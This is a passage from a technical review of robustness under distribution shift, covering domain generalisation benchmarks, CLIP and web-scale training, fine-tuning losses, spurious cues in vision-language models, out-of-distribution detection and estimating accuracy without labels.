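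One reply is that the datasets mostly lack the shifts that these methods address. In six of the seven, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably gives little information about the label. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. When test-domain labels guided the choice of settings, IRM scored 70.2% on this dataset and ERM 58.5%. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from this result, since IRM's average on the other six datasets was 1.8 points below ERM's. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues' argument about misspecified benchmarks also supports this reply, because a method for removing spurious features cannot have an advantage on a test where using those features improves the score.

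Model selection matters just as much, because a method that can find the right classifier is of little practical use if developers can't recognise it. When models were selected using validation images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM 52.0%. Colour is useful in those domains, so this selection rule favours settings that let the classifier use it.

### Comparisons since DomainBed

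Reported gains are larger for later methods, but they depend on which ERM result is used as the baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS averages of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for SAGM, a later method that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change. SAGM leads that ERM result by 2.6 points, but leads the ERM result in DomainBed by only 0.7 points.

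The baseline has also improved. ERM++ adds refinements such as warming up the last layer and averaging the network's weights over training, according to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026). *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes ERM++'s developers as finding that it beat all recent methods on DomainBed, and calls the strength of training on pooled data a persistent puzzle.

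Gains can also depend on how much of the network is trained. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* beat the other methods by at least two points on average on three DomainBed datasets when the pretrained layers were frozen. When all layers were trained and the photographs in PACS were held out, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. Photographs are the easiest style in PACS, however, so no method had much room to outperform the others.

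*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, from May 2026, is the largest recent comparison and covers classifiers that combine inputs such as video and sound. It compares methods using 7,402 trained networks across 95 tasks, with the same data splits and search procedure for every method. Its abstract describes the gains of specialised methods over ERM as marginal. This is accurate for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not for diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

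The rankings also changed from task to task. A method called MBCD was the best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, with 64.9% against 59.8% for ERM, but the worst at diagnosing motor faults. A developer with a new task would therefore have had trouble choosing a method in advance. On the motor task, every method scored far below the 99.9% reached by a network trained on labelled data from the test domain.

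### When a spurious feature can be removed

These mixed results may arise partly because some spurious features are much harder to remove than others. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs with d dimensions, of which k carry core features and the rest carry spurious ones. The learner must tell the two apart using labelled data from several domains. The main quantity is the diversity γ, which measures how much the spurious features' relation to the label differs between domains.

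If that relation is the same in every domain, no amount of data will do, because nothing distinguishes the spurious features from the core ones. Otherwise, under further assumptions about the distributions, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of domains × γ²).

Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, while doubling the number of similar domains only halves that number. The domains must also differ in enough directions. Zhou and colleagues' general condition for this requires at least d − k + 1 domains, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

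Even with enough data, the search for a solution can take too long. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems with a single core direction and as few as two domains. An exhaustive search solves these with a moderate number of examples but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that solved them would also solve a problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard: finding a hidden combination of a few features that predicts the label. The result depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

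Fast methods work when the problem has helpful structure, for example when the label's correlations with spurious features vary visibly between domains but its correlations with core features do not. Zhou and colleagues think Waterbirds and Colored MNIST come close to this, because each has one simple cue that shifts strongly. The shifts in most DomainBed datasets are subtler and involve many features at once, which would help explain why specialised methods do well on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST but add little on most of DomainBed.

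Their experiments support the value of diversity more clearly than the value of IRM. On Colored MNIST, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% and ERM's from 54% to 76%, so ERM gained almost as much. On Waterbirds, the "high diversity" condition removed the overall correlation between bird and background, which would help any method. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% with ERM and from 79% to 87% with group DRO.

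Before choosing a method, developers can estimate how diverse their domains are by computing how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between them. If the correlations vary little, Zhou and colleagues advise collecting data from more varied domains instead of more data from similar ones.

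## Training on web-scale data

The internet offers far more varied images than any collection labelled by hand. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP on images and captions from the internet. They collected 400 million pairs by searching for captions that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, taking at most 20,000 results for each. CLIP was much more accurate than earlier classifiers under several natural shifts, but researchers disagree about how much of this improvement was generalisation to unfamiliar images.

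### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. If uᵢ is the list for image i and vⱼ the list for caption j, the loss for image i is

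−log( exp(s · cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)) ),

where s is a scale that the model learns along with its weights. This is the cross-entropy for picking the right caption out of the N in the batch. A second loss does the same for picking the right image for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. The only supervision, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes, is which image belongs with which caption. Matching whole captions in this way was about four times as efficient as predicting the words in them.

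To classify a photograph, developers write a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a coyote", and choose the class whose caption is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the coyote caption and 0.25 to a bobcat caption, and the scale factor s is 100, the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the coyote.

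CLIP's accuracy depends on how the captions are worded. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction crane, and the word "crane" alone cannot distinguish them. Using full sentences and averaging over 80 different captions per class raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 5 points. CLIP reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

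### The gains of 2021

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that CLIP scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on five test sets with natural shifts. They describe zero-shot CLIP as the first method with substantial effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts) on all five. None of the training techniques that Taori and colleagues tested had achieved this.

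The difference was largest for images that were not ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a network trained only on ImageNet scored 79.2% on ImageNet but 38.0% on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, and 28.0% on sketches. CLIP scored 89.0% on ImageNet-R and 60.9% on sketches. The CLIP model was larger, so the training data may not explain the whole gap, but better accuracy on ImageNet cannot explain any of it.

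CLIP did much worse on specialised images. Without further training, it scored below 30% on the camera-trap and satellite datasets from WILDS, and Radford and colleagues found it weak at detecting tumours in lymph nodes.

### Better generalisation or familiar test images

In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, and found that the number of images, the use of captions and the loss function mattered little. They did not establish which property of the distribution was responsible. Varied photographs may teach a network features that also work on unfamiliar images, or the training data may already contain images like those in the tests. A sketch is unusual for a network trained on ImageNet, where about 1% of the images are renditions. If CLIP learned from millions of sketches, testing it on sketches instead of photographs only changes the proportions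 of image types it has already seen.

Removing copies of the test images from the training data is not enough to decide between these explanations. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) distinguishes such copies from domain contamination, where the training data contain other images in the same style as the test images. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had removed training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images, or about 12 million, were renditions.

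For the new study, the researchers started with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 200 million images. One researcher labelled 19,000 of these by hand. Images with fine texture, such as photographs, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and paintings, counted as renditions. Mixed and unclear cases formed a third class. The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images to sort the rest of the collection.

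They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural were natural, and 98% of those accepted as renditions were renditions. At that threshold, the natural-image classifier recognised only 41% of natural images, so they discarded most of the collection. The rest became LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The same classifiers removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

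Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

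A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on a random sample, though slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio was similar for datasets of 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs did not close the gap. The researchers did not match the objects shown in the two kinds of training image, but missing objects are unlikely to explain the gap, because the model trained on LAION-Natural recognised much the same classes well in photographs.

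Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. Their results don't support a claim this strong. The test sets have at least 200 classes each, so an accuracy of 17.8% is far above the 0.5% or so that guessing would give at most. Some of that accuracy may come from stylised images that the filter missed, since its precision for natural images was 95% on a separate set of test images. But they also found that models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, which suggests that some of what a network learns from photographs carries over to renditions.

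The experiment also leaves part of CLIP's advantage unexplained. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist almost entirely of photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so renditions cannot explain CLIP's gains on those test sets. LAION may contain more of the unusual viewpoints and settings found in these test sets, but nobody has tested this by filtering such images out.

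### Distortions that are rare on the web

A different approach is to build test images that web data are unlikely to contain. ImageNet-C, with its blur, noise and compression damage, no longer does this, because such flaws are common online. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six artificial distortions, each at five intensities:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
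- **Glitched** shifts parts of the photograph sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the photograph as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

They applied these to ImageNet validation photographs grouped into 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat", which gave about 131,000 test images.

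The LAION-C paper used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and covariances of image features in two collections, to check that its distortions were rarer in LAION than those of ImageNet-C. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim for the collections as a whole, but LAION may still contain some mosaics or glitched pictures. The paper also cites the lower accuracy on LAION-C as a sign that it is less familiar. This is weaker evidence, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying information.

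Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60%, while accuracy on LAION-C ranged from 19.2% to 67.5% among the 16 models with full results. They also tested 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, the person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 6%. The table compares the highest model score for each distortion with the people's scores.

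| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best single model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, but they come from different people, since each person was tested on only two of the distortions. Each person saw about 300 images per distortion, which gives their score a margin of error of five or six points. The first three rows are therefore close to a tie, but the models' lead in the other three is far too large to be due to chance.

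These results are hard to explain by data coverage alone. Not all models did badly on LAION-C, and people no longer had the large lead that they had in similar tests a few years earlier. Neither result would be expected if models could only handle conditions that were common in their training data. The amount of web data also does not predict the ranking well. A network trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, scored 47.1%, while a network trained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4%, although both had about 85% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The first network divides images into smaller patches, which may have helped.

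Including the test distortions in training still makes a large difference. Li and colleagues further trained a network on 336,000 photographs with the six distortions used in LAION-C, and its average accuracy on that benchmark rose from 57% to 88%. Its accuracy on the vertical lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%.

A high score on LAION-C does not mean that a model recognises objects as people do. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, so a model may be identifying a boat from the water still visible around it. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images. The two best models' training included filling in hidden parts of images, which may have prepared them for the shapes and stickers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because another model trained in a similar way scored only 11.8% on the shapes.

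### Losing robustness through fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model like CLIP, meaning they train it further on labelled data from their own task. This usually makes it more accurate on that task but can make it less accurate on other data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and obtained the following accuracies (in per cent).

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
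|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Old and new weights averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12 on ImageNet-A. ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, was the only shifted test set on which accuracy improved. Between two learning rates (training step sizes), accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift.

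The last row shows a remedy called WiSE-FT. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

with α = 0.5 in the table. It runs as fast as a single model and needs no extra training. On the WILDS camera traps, it improved the fine-tuned model's score at new sites by 6.2 points, even though CLIP did poorly there without fine-tuning.

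Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points normally gives a useless network. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and seems to stay in a region where the weights on the straight line between θ₀ and θ₁ also give high accuracy. Researchers do not fully understand why this happens. The benefit is easier to explain when developers fine-tune only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model gives a sketch a score of 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model gives it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the combined model chooses "lemon". Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to be more confident under shift and the fine-tuned model tended to be more confident on ImageNet, so each had more influence where it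 was more accurate.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same idea to language models. It averaged the weights of early and late checkpoints from fine-tuning, to combine the variety of the early checkpoint's answers with the accuracy of the late one's.

Averaging helps less when the fine-tuning dataset is small. Hwang and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet. For each version, they fine-tune a model on it and measure how the model's accuracy changes on the other seven. The table gives the average change in percentage points for two networks of the same design, both of which had also been trained on ImageNet before the experiment.

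| Method | First trained on two billion LAION images | Trained only on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All layers fine-tuned | −38.1 | +1.3 |
| Old and new weights averaged | −21.6 | +3.6 |
| Weights of four models averaged | −17.9 | +3.9 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | −2.0 | +0.7 |

The LAION network began with an average accuracy of about 60% on the shifted datasets, compared with 42% for the other network. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the LAION network's accuracy to 22% and left the other's at 43%. Averaging the LAION network's weights from before and after fine-tuning recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

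The small size of the fine-tuning datasets seems to matter more than unusual image styles, because fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs led to a similar collapse. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION model on only a few ImageNet training images per class, its accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets, and changing the learning rate or training length did not prevent this. They don't know why models trained on the most data lose the most. For a team with a few thousand labelled images, fine-tuning only the last layer is the safest of these options, though it usually improves accuracy on the team's own task by less.

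### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Their training data are too large for anyone to list every misleading correlation, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked backwards from mistakes. They built their test, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They collected 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images.
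2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone has an umbrella, although the sun is shining.
3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
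5. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

All 15 models tested scored 37.9% or lower on the original 124 questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They chose questions that would make GPT-4o score low (it scored 15.3%), and other models are likely to share some of its mistakes.

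The generated pictures give somewhat fairer results, especially for models that were not used to choose the cases. One of these, OpenAI's o3, scored 50.0% on pictures with the misleading feature and 85.5% on ordinary questions. This gap may still overstate the feature's effect, because the ordinary questions could be easier in other ways. Comparing o3's answers on the paired pictures with and without the feature would be a better test. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score quite differently.

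Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, but lowered it by 2 points on ordinary questions. Asking it only to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original questions to 25.0%.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on generated pictures for some of the misleading features and tested it on the original questions for the others. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. When they added ordinary questions to the training data, it scored 64.8% on the questions with misleading features and 74.5% on ordinary ones.

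Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general habit of looking at the whole scene. But the obvious answer was wrong in every spurious training example, so the model may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers, which would also explain why it did worse on ordinary questions. Another possible reason is that these features, like the background in the Gaussian model of birds, are often informative. For example, people with umbrellas are usually in the rain.

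## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating error after deployment

No training method makes a classifier right on every input, so its users need to know when to distrust it. They usually have plenty of new inputs but few labels for them. Low confidence is the most obvious warning sign, but a network can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

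A network computes a score fₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, while scores of 20 and 10 give it 99.995%.

Scores can grow in this way as an input moves away from the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiplied an input x by an ever larger number α and proved that αx eventually enters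 a region that it never leaves. From then on,

fₖ(αx) = α · (vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. The gap between the top two scores therefore grows in proportion to α, and the confidence tends to 100%. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same vₖ.

If a faulty machine recorded a patient's blood values a thousand times too high, a network of this kind could be almost certain of its diagnosis. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit as the input values increase.

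The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the others. A network can be overconfident on real images for a simpler reason, which is that it learns features that separate the known classes, and an unfamiliar object may have them too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that has learned only to tell trucks from cars and may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks.

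Changes to training or model design can reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues made noise images half of each training batch and penalised high confidence on them, including on versions slightly altered to raise the classifier's confidence. This also lowered confidence on unrelated image collections, while test error on the original task stayed similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score dominates those of the original classes far from the training data.

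### Scores and thresholds

Most practical detectors compute a single score for each input and abstain if it is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max pₖ, which is the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), after finding that it tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones.

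Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

and treated inputs with high energy as unfamiliar. Energy keeps the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards. Scores of 10 and 5 give the same confidence as scores of 6 and 1 (99.3%), but the energies are about −10 and −6. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 100% confident about an ordinary test image and 99% confident about a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

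However, energy does not solve the problem of very distant inputs. Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, and scores of 20 and 10 give −20. If the top score grows with distance, the more distant input gets a lower energy and so appears more familiar.

Other detectors use the features that the network computes before its last layer. If z is the list of features for an input, μ_c their average for class c and Σ their covariance matrix within classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

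D(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from a class average in units of the usual variation. Suppose that, within a class, one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another has a standard deviation of 0.5. An input 2 units from the average along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 16. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a later alternative, the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which does not assume that each class follows a normal distribution.

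Developers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out familiar inputs. This requires no unfamiliar examples, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts is unknown until someone tests it. Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on six other image collections and found that this share averaged 51% with the maximum softmax probability and 33% with energy. AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% on average and fell on two of the six collections.

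When unfamiliar inputs are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a new species. If the detector misses 33% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar photographs, it flags 67 photographs of the new species and 495 familiar ones, so only 12% of the flagged photographs show the new species. These scores also provide no guarantee about the errors that remain among unflagged inputs, unlike formal methods of learning with abstention.

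### New classes and familiar classes in a new form

When a classifier for dogs and cats rejects a photograph of a fox, no correct answer is lost, because neither label fits. But the classifier may well be right about a dog in a raincoat, so rejecting that photograph could discard a correct answer.

*COOkeD* (2025) describes the usual convention that detectors should reject only new classes. Familiar classes in an unfamiliar form count as in-distribution because the classifier ought to recognise them. But in most tests, the familiar classes appear only in ordinary photographs, so a detector can score well by reacting to any change in style. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore added a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector must accept corrupted images, renditions and photographs from ImageNetV2 while rejecting new classes. They tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet.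 All the current approaches performed considerably worse on the full-spectrum test, and no method was best on every dataset. Data augmentation helped in both the standard and full-spectrum tests.

Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs can make it generalise worse. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and uses a loss that rewards the network for giving every class equal probability on them. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

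A single score cannot in general distinguish a noisy photograph from a photograph of a new species. The difference matters because a team might clean up the noisy photograph but would need to retrain the classifier to handle the new species. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that very different distributions can produce the same distribution of any one score, unless the score almost completely determines the input. In its experiments, detectors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, but their scores were of little use for identifying the kind of unfamiliar image. The paper's method compares each image with versions reconstructed from several levels of added noise, and keeps a list of measurements instead of one number.

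### What detection scores measure

Users mainly want to know whether a prediction is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* shows why even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be enough to determine this. In one of its examples, a CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of artificially brightened ones. At those rates, if 1,000 images of each kind arrived, a detector that rejected all the brightened images and no others would discard 804 correct predictions along with 196 wrong ones, and let through 63 errors.

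The same paper simulated perfect detectors for two kinds of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images all came from new classes, the typical simulated detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest were on familiar images. Six real detectors also ranked differently on catching errors than on spotting unfamiliar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites later studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting wrong predictions.

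Judging detectors by how many of the classifier's errors they catch is closer to what users need, and it avoids defining where the training distribution ends. The result still depends on the mix of inputs in the test. For example, being good at spotting new species does little to improve a detector's score if the test contains no new species.

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, that the scores do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Low confidence means several known classes fit about equally well, which also happens with ordinary photographs that contain several objects. A large distance means the features are unusual, but training does not require a network to learn features that distinguish a new class. When the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with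 an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. With 14 larger networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the network's output missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Li and colleagues also tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. On a difficult set of new classes, its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect, even when the features came from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

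Even a perfect model of the training distribution would not necessarily make the best detector. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A rule that flags the least probable 5% of familiar values flags everything beyond ±1.96 and catches 52% of the unfamiliar inputs. Flagging only values above 1.645 raises just as many false alarms but catches 64%. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, this second rule would catch almost none of them. The best rule depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, which developers seldom know in advance.

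Some of Li and colleagues' evidence is weaker. They count it as a failure that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs in a second collection. But that collection uses the same three labels, so the model may have been right to accept many of its pairs.

A detector can also miss things that are obvious to people. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify skin lesions using only photographs without ink marks, and tested whether 40 detection methods could detect ink. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the other methods also did worse on marks that looked less like the lesions. Digitally recolouring other objects in the photographs, such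 as colour charts, helped rule out differences between the images as the cause.

This may be because colour changes mostly moved the features in directions where they already varied a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions. Ignoring the directions most sensitive to colour reduced the effect for several methods.

### Detection with vision-language models

With models such as CLIP, researchers who study out-of-distribution detection ask whether an image belongs to any of the classes the user has named. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, point out that CLIP's training data are so broad that "different from the training data" no longer describes the task. CLIP has probably seen thousands of foxes, but a fox is still out-of-distribution for a user who lists only dogs and cats.

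Some methods use only the user's list and apply the softmax to the similarities between the image and each class name. Others add names of things outside the list. NegLabel picks these names from large collections of words according to their distance from the user's classes, and another method generates them with a language model. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.24 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat". With a scale factor of 100, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 98%. If the list also contains "fox", with a similarity of 0.29, the probability of "dog" falls below 1%. This works only if the added names include a suitable word.

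Miyai and colleagues found that the research had largely converged on this task and on industrial inspection, which looks for defects in products. They also describe a move to harder tests, which divide ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown. Earlier tests took the unknown images from other collections, which made them easier to tell from the known ones.

Better tests have not shown any one detector to be best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors on 17 domains. The Mahalanobis distance had the best average result but failed on ImageNet. NegLabel's worst result was better than any other detector's, but it still did badly on CIFAR-100 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The paper also reports that an image in a popular test set of "far" out-of-distribution data was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image. A ranking from one dataset may not hold on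 another, so developers need to test detectors on inputs like those they expect in use.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes developers only need to know how often a classifier is wrong at a new site, not which predictions are wrong. One method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled photographs from the old sites. If the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000, the developers choose a threshold, say 0.62, that its confidence exceeds on 900 of the 1,000. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on only 780 of 1,000 photographs from the new site, they estimate its accuracy there at 78%.

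Another method estimates accuracy from the agreement between models. When models' accuracies before and after a shift lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree often lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy after the shift.

No such method can work for every shift. In the two worlds that differ only in the labels of snowy photographs, the confidence values and agreement rates are identical, but the accuracy differs. The methods depend on mistakes coming with lower confidence or with disagreement. Under the threshold of 0.62, the network's labelling of a bobcat as "cat" with a confidence of 0.82 would count as correct.

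Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their actual accuracies. The table gives results for the two methods above and shows how many of the ten methods had a correlation over 0.7.

| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Methods over 0.7 |
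|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| New camera traps (WILDS) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

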